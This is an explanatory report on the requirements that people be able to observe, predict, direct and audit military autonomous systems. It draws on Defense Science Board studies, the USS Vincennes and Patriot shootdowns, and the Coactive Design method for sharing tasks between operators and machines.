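# Directability and auditability requirements for military autonomous systems

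## What does it mean to direct and to audit an autonomous military system?

A military autonomous system is a vehicle, weapon or piece of software that can devise and choose its own course of action towards a goal, within limits people have set. Examples include some undersea vehicles that search for mines and some programs that help a headquarters plan. Such a system is directable if people or other machines can intervene in what it does, correct it or stop it in time. It is auditable if it keeps an unalterable, understandable record of the reasoning behind its decisions, so that somebody can later establish why it acted as it did. These definitions follow the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the main American statement of both requirements.

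### The Defense Science Board

The Defense Science Board was a committee of outside experts who advised the US Secretary of Defense. In November 2014 the under secretary for acquisition and technology asked the Board which scientific, engineering and policy problems hindered wider military use of autonomy. The study team finished gathering information in August 2015 and published its report in June 2016. The report's account of what machines can do is therefore more than a decade old, but the definitions hardly depend on that account.

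The Board's findings were advice and, according to the report's title page, do not necessarily represent the official position of the Department of Defense. In January 2026 the Secretary approved a successor, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which takes over the work of the DSB and a sister committee. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced that it would close both older boards once the new one existed. The new board is also only advisory. Under its *Charter*, filed in February 2026, members study what senior officials assign in writing and give no advice on individual purchases.

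### Autonomous, automated and remotely operated

According to the Defense Science Board, autonomy begins when someone delegates a decision to an entity authorized to act within specific boundaries. A system that must follow prescriptive rules exactly is automated, whereas an autonomous system can compose several courses of action and choose among them using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

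An undersea vehicle that runs up and down a rectangle of seabed, turning at points an engineer fixed in advance, is automated. If it can break off the pattern to look at an object from a second angle, based on its battery charge and the time left, it is autonomous in that respect. The Board held that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities. An unmanned vehicle is not necessarily autonomous. When the Board wrote, people still steered the vast majority of military robots and unmanned vehicles by remote control.

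The Board also distinguished autonomy "at rest", which operates only in software, such as planning tools and expert advisory systems, from autonomy "in motion", which has a physical presence, such as robots and vehicles. It used Amazon to illustrate both, with the engine that recommends books as autonomy at rest and the line that packs them as autonomy in motion. The difference affects what it takes to stop a system. An operator can usually halt a planning program and lose only the plan, but an aircraft will fall if its software halts, so its designers have to give it something safe to do when an operator intervenes.

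Weapons rules define autonomy differently. Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, treats as autonomous any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The test is whether an operator still has to intervene, regardless of how the machine selects targets. A weapon that picks targets by fixed rules could therefore count as autonomous under the directive but only as automated under the DSB's definition. Just Security goes further and argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning because different groups use competing definitions. When a claim about autonomy matters, it is worth checking which definition it uses.

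### Four properties, and what their absence looks like

The Defense Science Board named low observability, predictability, directability and auditability among the characteristics that can undercut trust in a team of people and machines. One of the Board's own projects involved the US Navy's MK 18 Mod 2, an uncrewed undersea vehicle that hunts for mines. As the Board described operations at the time, the vehicle searched, operators at a command centre used its data to classify what it had found, and a separate mission then destroyed the mines, with a crewed craft inside the minefield. The Board proposed adding target-recognition software that would identify mine-like objects during the dive and send a remote operator a request to confirm each one. The hypothetical failures that follow assume a vehicle with that upgrade.

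Observability is the degree to which a system shows its teammates its current state and actions. If silt degrades the vehicle's sonar while its symbol on the operator's screen keeps moving along the planned track, the operator will wrongly count the lane as searched. The Board uses "teammate" for any person or machine that works with the system. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether a machine can be a teammate in any fuller sense, but the definition does not depend on the answer.

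Predictability is the degree to which teammates can anticipate what the system will do next. The Board pointed out that a competently built machine may show its current state well and still not indicate what it will do next. In the minefield, the operator might see the vehicle's position, battery level and every contact, then watch it leave its lane without knowing whether it will come back, surface, or carry on into water where a crewed boat is working. The operator can partly anticipate such behavior by knowing the vehicle's envelope of competence, the range of conditions in which it has been shown to work as intended. An operator who knows that the recognition software does badly on rocky ground can expect trouble there.

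Directability is the ability of people or other machines to "intervene, correct, or terminate actions in a timely and appropriate manner", as the Board put it. An operator might intervene by holding the vehicle where it is, correct it by telling it that the supposed mine is a lobster pot and sending it on, or terminate the mission. If the vehicle accepts only an abort command, the operator can only terminate, and will probably hesitate to do so when in doubt because aborting would end the whole sortie. Directability is also missing if the vehicle accepts all these commands but no message can reach it until it next surfaces.

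The Board tied directability to the moment "when something goes wrong". The term is broader in joint activity theory, which studies tasks where each party's actions depend on the other's. There it means the capacity to assess and adapt what others do as conditions change, according to *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026). By that definition, sending a healthy vehicle to a more urgent stretch of water also counts as direction. A system that people can direct only in emergencies could satisfy the Board's wording and still be awkward to work with every day.

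Auditability is a system's ability to preserve and communicate an unalterable, understandable record of the reasoning behind its decisions and actions. Suppose a ship strikes a mine in a lane that an autonomous underwater vehicle had marked as clear. The vehicle's memory holds its track and the label "rock" at the mine's location, but no sonar image and no trace of how the software chose that label. This record fails the definition because it shows what the vehicle did but not why. A complete record would also fail if nobody could interpret it, or if someone could have edited it between the dive and the inquiry.

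The Board cited *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a method for designing robots that work closely with people, for observability, predictability and directability. For auditability, it cited M. R. Endsley, who writes on how operators keep track of a changing situation. Separate sources make sense here because people who share a task with a machine need to observe, predict and direct it during the task, whereas the record mostly serves people who weren't present.

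### Why each property depends on the others

A stop command is of little use to an operator who cannot tell when it is needed. If the display does not show that the sonar is silted, the operator will let the vehicle run on, however good the controls are. The operator may also need to anticipate what will happen next in order to have time to act, because some errors become visible only when it is too late to undo them. Even with an excellent display and good foresight, an operator cannot intervene without a means of sending commands.

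In a table of projected technologies, the Defense Science Board listed observability and directability as likely in the near term, but mutual predictability between people and machines as something that "may be available long term". If that ordering was right, operators would for a time have screens and controls for machines whose actions they could not reliably predict. Machines that learn make prediction harder. The Board warned that their behaviour can drift from what operators expect and may surprise them in the middle of an operation.

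Auditability cannot make up for missing directability, because an audit comes too late to prevent the harm it examines. An inquiry into the mine strike cannot bring back the ship. But auditability shares much of its engineering with observability. The Board argued that making a system's picture of the situation and its decision-making traceable can help explain its choices both during operations and in a later investigation. Old records can also help the next operator. The Board suggested giving human teammates a history of the machine's training and experience, much as colleagues use a soldier's service history and rank to judge what to expect. The comparison is weaker if the machine has learned or received new software since the record was last updated.

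### The people involved

Four roles recur in discussions of these requirements, and the people in each role need something different from the machine. On a small team, one person may fill more than one role.

The operator runs the system during the mission and, in the example, answers its requests to confirm a contact. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Department removed the word "human" before "operator" when it reissued Directive 3000.09, but that the new text defines an operator as a person. Operators need observability, predictability and directability within minutes or seconds, so a record that becomes readable the following week does not help them.

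The commander decides whether to send the vehicle, and later whether to send ships through the lane. A Department of Defense release on the directive refers separately to persons who authorise the use of a weapon, direct its use or operate it. Commanders give most of their direction before launch, by limiting the area, duration and permitted actions. The Defense Science Board wanted only humans to be able to change a mission's parameters or the rules of engagement, the orders that state when force is allowed. A commander may never touch the controls, and depends on the operator's reports and the testers' findings.

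Testers establish how the system behaves and the limits within which it performs competently. They work mainly before the system enters service, but the Board argued that evaluation should continue throughout its life because both software and behaviour will change. Testers can also use the audit record to check why the system produced a result. If the vehicle labels a mine correctly in a trial, they cannot tell from the label alone whether the software responded to the mine or to something incidental, such as the patch of sand where the test staff had laid it.

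Investigators arrive after an accident, an unlawful strike or a near miss. The Board's list of people who must be able to judge a system's trustworthiness includes operators, commanders, designers, testers, lawmakers and the American public, but not investigators. The need for them follows from the definition of auditability. Because an investigator was not present and may have reason to doubt both the manufacturer and the unit, the record has to be unalterable as well as readable.

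### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate often reduces this question to where a human stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The Defense Science Board matched the first arrangement to weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets, and the second to weapons that an operator supervises and can halt.

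The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are less precise than they sound. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the directive was reissued in 2023, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in Department policy. The DSB was inconsistent about what a person on the loop does. One of its diagrams shows that person permitting actions outside the system's designed constraints to exploit an opportunity, which is nearly the opposite of standing by to stop the system.

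Neither phrase specifies whether a person can intervene in time. To stop an action, a person must notice the problem, understand it, decide and send a command, and the system must respond, all before the action becomes irreversible. The Defense Science Board explained that in many air and missile defence systems, the operator first helps to identify targets and launches an interceptor, then the system switches to an automatic mode and keeps engaging targets unless the operator calls it off. The operator is on the loop by any definition, but whether they can call off a given engagement depends on how many seconds they have and what else they are doing. The Board considered it well documented that people who must suddenly take over from automation while busy with another task often fail to diagnose a complex problem.

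Approval in advance also has limits. The operator in the loop may confirm a contact from one poor image, and a charge may be impossible to recall once it is on its way to the target. But requiring approval does ensure that a mine-hunting vehicle waits if its link to the operator fails, whereas a vehicle that needs only supervision carries on. This difference matters because the Board listed intermittent communications among the conditions for which autonomy is useful.

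### Prototype, experiment and programme of record

A prototype is a working version that engineers build to learn whether a design is feasible, useful or producible before anyone commits to production. An experiment is a trial in which users try a system, or a way of using it, to find out what they need. It does not certify the system. A programme of record is an acquisition programme with approved requirements and its own budget line, set up to field a system in quantity. The Defense Science Board's mine-hunting project combined a prototype with an experiment. Sailors would try an upgraded vehicle alongside its developers, work out how to use it and identify its strengths and limits. After four years, the project would hand the equipment over to the Navy's 5th Fleet.

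## Why do defence studies say these properties are needed, and do past accidents support them?

The Defense Science Board asked for its four properties as part of a wider argument about trust. It argued that no designer can make a machine that is trustworthy in every situation in war, so people must be able to tell, while the machine is working, whether they should still rely on it, and to act if they should not. The Board based this argument largely on briefings and its members' judgement. Two accidents offer a partial check, because official investigators examined both closely. In each, American crews used highly automated weapons to shoot down aircraft that posed no threat to them.

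### The argument from trust

The Board began by noting that armed forces often have to use autonomous systems in surroundings they could neither arrange nor map beforehand, and where sending a person to help may be impossible. A firm that automates a warehouse can arrange the building to suit the machines and leave the awkward cases to people. It also rarely faces an intelligent opponent who wants the machines to fail, whereas a military opponent gains when they do. The Board expected such opponents to use deception and direct force, or to raise the risk that a machine would kill civilians or its own side.

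Machines also sense and reason differently from the people they work with. A vehicle that maps the seabed by sonar starts from different information than a sailor looking at a camera picture. Some software, such as a deep neural network (a program that learns patterns from large sets of examples), may reach its answer very differently from a human decision-maker. People often judge a colleague's likely mistakes by imagining themselves in the same position, but this works poorly with machines. The operator therefore needs a display showing the machine's state and planned actions, whereas a guess might be enough with a human colleague.

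A machine may also fail to detect a change in its own circumstances. The Board called this a lack of self-awareness, using the term for modest abilities such as tracking battery level or detecting that the system has left the conditions its designers assumed. Sensing ice on a wing is fairly conventional. Spoofing, in which an opponent transmits false satellite-navigation signals, is harder to detect because the vehicle may go on computing a position that looks normal. If the operator's display relies only on the vehicle's own estimate, it will repeat the error, even if it shows everything the vehicle has computed.

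People and machines can also pursue different goals even when no equipment has failed. The Board cited airliner accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the glide slope, the descent path to the runway, while the flight computer was executing a go-around, a climb away from it. Better training can reduce such conflicts, but the Board thought that designers of future systems might also have to give the machine more information about the operator's goals.

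The last difficulty is that systems that learn will eventually behave in ways not covered by the tests that cleared them for service. The Board similarly said that software whose functions evolve gives attackers more openings, and that testers will not find all of them before the system is in use.

These points lead to the Board's main conclusion. Testers can examine only a limited range of conditions, and war, opponents and learning will all push a system beyond that range. Earlier test results are then of little use to the operator, who depends instead on observability, predictability and directability. Designers and trainers later depend on the audit record to fix what went wrong. The Board therefore wanted design, testing, training and operations to form a continuous cycle, with simulation and red teams (independent groups that think like the adversary) at every stage.

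Most of this is persuasive as reasoning, but it supports some of the properties better than others. The case for observability and directability follows almost directly from the premise that systems will operate outside the conditions they were tested in. The case for auditability is weaker. The study team said it had grappled with whether a "black box" audit trail would increase trust at all. The Board went on to require an audit record, but presented no measurement that would settle the question.

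The argument also assumes that the person who steps in will judge better than the machine at that moment. Of the argument's assumptions, this is the one that the accidents test most severely. The person will sometimes judge better because they know something the machine cannot sense, but the same deception, noise or shortage of time may confuse both.

### Trusting too much and too little

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance in the situation warrants. The Board held that both over-trust and under-trust lead people to misapply autonomous systems. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report by the office of U.S. Air Force chief scientist Mica Endsley, placed complacency at one end of a scale and resistance at the other. The Board later cited Endsley's work in discussing auditability.

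An operator who over-trusts the mine-hunting vehicle will accept the label "rock" even where the software is known to do badly, and a ship may then hit a mine. Under-trust is a less obvious danger. An operator who doubts every label may send the vehicle back over water it has already searched correctly, or ask for a crewed boat to check. Both waste the Navy's time, and the crewed boat also puts sailors back into the minefield the vehicle was supposed to keep them out of.

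Under-trust was a practical concern for the American forces before 2016. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concluded that the services were underusing functions that already worked, such as automated take-off and landing, and automatic return to base when an aircraft loses its communications link. The causes it named included operators' lack of trust and the services' rush to send unmanned systems to war without adequate training or support.

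Operators cannot calibrate their trust in a system from an overall reliability figure. As the U.S. Air Force office explained, they have to assess how well the system does a particular task in a particular situation. The office listed many things that distort this assessment, including workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. Recent failures have a strong effect, as people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, so a crew that has relied on a system too much may rely on it too little after a single bad day.

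More trust is therefore a poor goal in itself, because a reassuring display could raise an operator's confidence without making it match the system's performance any better. The Air Force office advised against lifelike avatars and glib conversational interfaces for roughly this reason, since they can lead people to overestimate what a system can do.

### What the other studies asked for, and on what evidence

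The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force is best known for rejecting "levels of autonomy", scales that rank systems by how much they do without a person, from manual control to full autonomy. After reviewing many studies of these scales that the Department of Defense had paid for, the task force judged the scales unhelpful to designers and in some ways counterproductive. It argued that they drew attention to the computer, when what mattered was how the computer and its operator worked together, and that they implied a designer could build a vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission.

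An unmanned aircraft might fly itself to a search area, leave a person to identify what its camera finds, and then land itself. A single autonomy rating for the whole aircraft would hide the only stage at which a person makes the important decision. The task force wanted designers to state which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer, to let that division change with the phase of the mission and the level of command, and to make the resulting trade-offs visible. It also asked for tests suited to autonomy and for operational training that explicitly builds trust.

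The Air Force office kept levels of autonomy, but the way it used them meets much of the task force's complaint. It described six levels, from fully manual operation through decision aids and supervisory control to full autonomy. It applied them to separate functions and expected the level for each function to change with circumstances. The two still disagree about whether the labels help designers or lead them to think about the machine alone.

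On other matters, the Air Force office went into more detail than either Board study. It advised designers to automate only where necessary and at the lowest level that will do the job. It wanted the operator to see the system's current goals, assumptions and projected actions, and how much confidence to place in its data. It also told designers to explicitly weigh explainability against speed and adaptability, because simple logical rules are slow and brittle but easy to explain, whereas a neural network may be fast and adaptive but hard to explain.

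One of the office's examples is hard to reconcile with a general demand for directability. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system takes control at the last possible instant, flies the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. The office used this system to illustrate full autonomy, in which the human cannot intervene, but elsewhere it wanted manual override to be available when a system acts by itself. The F-16 pilot may be unconscious, or may not have time to use an override. For some functions, people can therefore direct the machine only by setting limits beforehand.

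In *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012), the Naval Research Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers to the Navy, concentrated on how crews come to trust a machine. The panel wanted sailors involved from design onwards, with repeated trials in which the operator and the machine work together. A new system might begin under complete human control and need less supervision as it demonstrated competence. The panel compared this to the way the Navy tests people, by seeing whether they can complete a task under varying conditions. Under this approach, checking a product against its specification would no longer be enough. If trials cover only easy conditions, however, crews will learn to trust the system there and may carry that trust into hard conditions.

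These studies rest mainly on expert judgement. The Naval Research Advisory Committee panel gathered its information in about four months and met more than 80 specialists from government, universities and industry. The 2016 Board relied on briefings about a sample of military programmes, commercial work and foreign activity. It concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, though its co-chairs conceded that this was difficult to quantify. The Board set out its trust argument without comparing accident rates for systems with and without the four properties.

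The panels were also not independent of one another. The naval advisers quoted the 2012 task force's report and described their own work as essentially confirming earlier studies. The Air Force office cited the same report, and the 2016 Board cited both that report and Endsley. Their agreement is still some evidence, since the people involved had wide experience, but it is weaker evidence than the same answer from four independent inquiries. The Department had also asked the 2012 task force to find ways of using autonomy "more aggressively", which gave its members a reason to look hard for under-trust.

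*Autonomous Horizons* has a firmer base because it draws on decades of research in human factors, the study of how people perform when they work with equipment. The Air Force office cited Endsley and Kiris (1995), who studied how automation leaves people out of the loop and slow to notice trouble. It concluded from such work that people follow events better when they take an active part in the task. It also warned that a faulty decision aid can make a person more likely to err than no aid at all. It cited an evaluation of flight-planning tools by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) to support a different kind of aid, in which the software points out problems in a plan that a person has already made. A person who forms an opinion before seeing the computer's is less likely simply to adopt the computer's.

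This research gives good reason to worry about displays, attention and misplaced reliance, but it is less direct evidence for the Board's full list. Much of it comes from cockpits and simulated tasks, and it is far more relevant to observability and predictability than to whether an unalterable record makes later operations safer.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The Los Angeles Times put the death toll at 290 (*Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*).

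The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and weapons. Aegis recorded the engagement, and the Navy had the data tapes carried by hand to a weapons laboratory for analysis. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) combined the recorded timeline with the crew's testimony. The two differed so sharply that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why.

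| | What crew members reported | What the ship's data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode II, code 1100, which intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s | Mode III only on the ship's main radar system |
| Altitude | Falling fast, by about 1,000 feet per mile | Rising steadily, to more than 13,000 feet when the captain fired |
| Flight path | Off its route and in an attack profile | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from the centre line |

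The first error probably began with a stray signal. Ships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query and reading the coded reply. An operator on the Vincennes had set a separate indicator to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and the setting had to be moved by hand to follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The Mode II code appeared early in the flight and never returned, but the operator had already announced an F-14 and the crew had entered that label in the system. Other people in the control room saw a firm identification, with no indication that it rested on a code seen only early in the flight.

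The mistake about altitude is harder to understand. The crew member who passed track information around the control room repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at his own station would have shown it climbing. Three others supported him, but it is unclear whether they reached that view independently. The captain's main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude available on the console in front of him, but passed on the reports without checking. He later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

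The layout of the displays made such a check less likely. Captain Will Rogers and his senior officers got their main shared picture from four large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only on small readouts at individual stations, and Rogers did not normally use his because he preferred to rely on operators who had more training with it.

Rogers also had very little time. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region and reviewed the inquiry, calculated that Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired and had less than a minute for the final decision. The first false report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before that decision. He was also directing a fight against small boats, with one of his guns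 out of action.

Lack of directability did not cause this accident. People controlled the decision throughout, and Aegis did not launch until the captain gave the order. He had already held fire once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because his crew had detected no radar emissions to support the identification. Having a human in the loop did not ensure that the decision was based on the correct altitude.

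This case gives stronger support to the need for observability. The system held accurate data that the people making the decision did not absorb, and the reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one piece of information would have settled the matter. The aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. On Crowe's view, a better display might well not have changed the outcome. He still recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that it redesign the displays to help commanders pick out crucial information.

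The accident most strongly supports auditability. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Several witnesses had agreed that the airliner was descending, so an inquiry that relied on testimony alone could easily have concluded the same.

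Investigators could establish from the tapes what the consoles had displayed, but not why a trained man read a climb as a descent. The medical team proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person under stress who is already convinced of one story may reject data that conflict with it. This explanation is plausible, but no machine record could confirm it, because an audit trail of a computer's reasoning leaves out the reasoning of the people working with it.

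### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Vincennes crew erred despite having correct data from the ship's computer, whereas in Iraq fifteen years later the Patriot system's computer made the false identification. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his carrier (The Register, 2004). The two incidents killed three airmen.

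The Defense Science Board (2005) examined both incidents in a study of Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. The system had misclassified friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and as a tactical ballistic missile. These errors were especially dangerous because Patriot crews were under orders to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but had no assigned role in defending against aircraft. A false label could therefore lead a battery to engage an aircraft that it had no task to engage.

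Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board's task force accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. In the Iraq war, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force put this at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

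How far a crew should trust an alarm depends on the numbers of friendly sorties and enemy missiles as well as on the software's error rate. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile, a rate chosen only for illustration. Over 41,000 sorties, it will produce about two false alarms. If it also detects all nine real missiles, nearly one alarm in five will be false. Now suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles during 1,000 friendly sorties. If the same software detects them all, it will produce an average of 0.05 false alarms, so about one alarm in 2,000 will be false. Obeying every alarm would be well-calibrated trust in the second case but dangerous over-trust in the first.

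The crews could not have identified false alarms through scepticism alone; they also needed other information, much of which was missing. Mode IV, the coded signal meant to identify friendly military aircraft, "performed very poorly", and the task force noted that many exercises had already revealed the problem. Links between Patriot, airborne radar and naval systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone", and sometimes even its connection to its own battalion headquarters was poor. According to the British account reported by The Register, the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, and the American crew was inexperienced and lacked equipment that could have helped it recognise the aircraft.

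The public record contains no useful detail on how long the crews had to decide. The task force published only a summary, which contains no decision times, and its full report is classified. Outside readers therefore cannot work out whether an operator who doubted the label would have had time to question it, call headquarters and hold fire. This is a serious gap in the public evidence for directability, because the value of a veto depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

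The Patriot task force heard from Army and Air Force investigators, among many others, over several months, but reported that there was "often insufficient data" to establish the exact causes, so it listed shortfalls instead. In the Vincennes inquiry, Fogarty was able to compare testimony with a recorded sequence of events within weeks.

SpaceNews reported that the task force had concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy. Under the definitions the Board adopted in 2016, "automation" is the better word, because the published account describes the software sorting objects into categories but does not describe it devising courses of action. The same caution applies to calling Aegis autonomous. Neither accident involved a machine that learned during operations or improvised a plan, so neither tests the Board's warnings about such machines.

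### Were these failures of the crews?

Many people who read the official findings in 1988 drew a simpler lesson from the Iran Air disaster, that the sailors were at fault and not Aegis. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported the same conclusion. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data, and that the Navy had never claimed it could identify types of aircraft. Crist criticised the air-warfare adviser for failing to check a figure in front of him. A change in the ship's watch organisation had also put an inexperienced officer in a post that might otherwise have provided a second check.

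Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the crew of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. This suggests that a crew could reach the right answer from the available signals, although the comparison is imperfect because the Sides crew was not making the final decision for a ship they believed was under air attack.

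Training and rules were also at fault in the Patriot cases. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that it had trained Patriot control officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board's task force called for safe return corridors, which would have given pilots an agreed route home and crews a reason to doubt an alarm inside it. Neither better training nor return corridors would require a new control on the operator's console.

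The objection is right about controls in the narrow sense. A better stop button would not have saved Flight 655, because the captain could already prevent the shot by withholding the order. It might not have helped the Tornado much either, if the Patriot crew believed the label and had no reliable information to check it against.

Human-factors researchers reply that crew error often needs explaining itself. The U.S. Air Force office, summarising their work, attributed many lapses to conditions that designers create. People monitor poorly over long periods and become passive when a machine does the work. Some interfaces don't give them the information or feedback they need. Bad advice from a machine can also lead operators into mistakes they might not have made alone. If the Army gives a crew largely automatic equipment and trains them to trust the software, their failure to question an alarm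 is close to what the Army prepared them to do. Blaming the operator in that case leaves most of the training and design behind the error unchanged.

Official reactions partly support this. After clearing the Vincennes crew of negligence, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Patriot task force wanted more operator control and said this would require changing software, displays and training together. In his preface to *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre argued that the American military could draw lessons from decades of experience as it adopted more sophisticated autonomous systems.

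The human-factors reply seems to me-too easily to excuse everyone, however, if it treats any error as proof of bad design.

 

The adviser could have checked the correct altitude in a moment on a console within reach. The research shows that certain displays make certain mistakes more likely, which is a good reason to change them, but it cannot establish that a clearer screen would have saved the airliner.

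The two cases also suggest that more human control is not enough by itself to prevent such accidents. The Patriot task force recommended more human control because crews had deferred to the software. But the Vincennes crew had full control and fired on an airliner that the ship's own radar was tracking correctly. Requiring approval for each Patriot launch would have helped only if the crew had an independent indication that the target was friendly, enough time to consider it, and the habit of checking for it.

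Crist asked the Navy to consider building measures of human performance into its battle simulations, so that it could assess how overload and stress affect a crew. Researchers could use the same method to get better evidence on the disputed question of altitude. They could simulate the last minutes of Flight 655 with many crews, give half of them a large screen that shows the aircraft climbing, and count how many in each group fire.

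## What does an operator need in order to direct an autonomous system?

Anyone who directs an autonomous system must be able to tell when to step in, give a command that suits the problem, and give it early enough to take effect. The Vincennes case showed that the authority to hold fire is not enough by itself. The amount of information and the number of commands an operator needs depend on the task, so designers have to determine both for each task.

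### Taking a task apart

Coactive Design, the method from which the Defense Science Board took three of its four properties, gives designers a procedure for working out what an operator needs. Johnson and colleagues start from capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot that has to fetch something from the next room but cannot open the door depends on a person for that step. This dependency is "hard" because the job fails without help. In a "soft" dependency, help improves the result but isn't required, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. In Johnson and colleagues' experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies.

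Designers traditionally divided a task between people and machines by giving each part to whichever did it better. Johnson and colleagues object that this overlooks the coordination between the parts. A vehicle may be better at finding objects and a sailor better at identifying them, but the right picture still has to reach the sailor in time, and the sailor's answer has to get back to the vehicle.

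Designers using the method identify where people and machines depend on each other, choose which of these relationships to support, build the support, evaluate the change and start again. For the first step, they fill in an interdependence analysis table. They list the parts of the task and the capacities each part requires, name a performer and one or more supporters, and give each of them a colour.

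The performer is marked green if able to do the part, yellow if able but not perfectly reliable, orange if able to do some of it but not enough, and red if unable. For the supporter, green means that help from this person or machine might save time or effort, yellow that it would improve reliability, orange that it is essential, and red that the supporter cannot help.

The table below applies the scheme to the mine-hunting vehicle as it deals with a sonar contact. The ratings are illustrative, and a real team would take them from trials.

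| Part of the task | Vehicle (performer) | Operator (supporter) | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the search lane | Green | Red: has no better position data | Nothing extra |
| Notice an object on the sonar | Yellow: misses some on rocky ground | Yellow: can spot missed objects | The image and its quality; a list of seabeds where the software does badly; a command to repeat the lane |
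| Judge whether the object is a mine | Orange: can only suggest a label | Orange: must confirm | The image, label and confidence; how long the vehicle will wait; commands to confirm, reject or look again |
| Choose a route to the next contact | Green | Green: may know a quicker order | The planned route before departure; a command to change the order |

In the third row the dependency is hard, because the Board's concept requires a person to confirm each contact. The designers now ask what information the operator and the vehicle need to share, who needs it from whom, and when. The operator has to observe the image, the suggested label and the software's confidence in that label. They have to predict how long the vehicle will wait for an answer and what it will do next. They also need a way to send the vehicle back for a second look, because if the image is blurred, an operator who can only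 confirm or reject will have to guess.

Designers then swap the roles and fill in the table again. With the operator as performer, the task of judging the object might be rated yellow, because people also misread poor images, and the vehicle could improve reliability by showing the object from another angle. Johnson and colleagues insist on analyzing both arrangements, and their definition of directability includes being directed by others as well as directing them.

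A remedy can create new needs. A blind person who gets a guide dog to find the way then needs a way to control where the dog goes. In the minefield, a vehicle that requests confirmation needs a working link and a rule for what to do when nobody replies. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier robot, by Fong (2001), that could ask a person whether it was looking at rocks and proceeded on its own judgement if the answer was late. That is reasonable for a robot avoiding an obstacle, but for a possible mine, the designers might prefer the vehicle to mark the object as unresolved and move on.

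Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, which is a reason not to display everything in the table. They tell designers to aim for enough to support the relationships they have chosen. *AI Enabling Technologies*, a 2019 survey of the field, described how much is enough for a particular task as an open research question. The table can show that an operator needs a sonar image, but designers will have to experiment to find out how sharp it must be.

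Engineers have used the method on real machines. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies it to a humanoid robot that approaches and opens a door, and uses colours to mark where a weak step harms later ones. Team IHMC, from the Florida institute where Johnson and two of his co-authors worked, used the method to design its operator interface for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a later analysis of how the method led to the team's success. Contest teams also differ in their programmers and hours of practice, so a good result is weak evidence of how much the method contributed.

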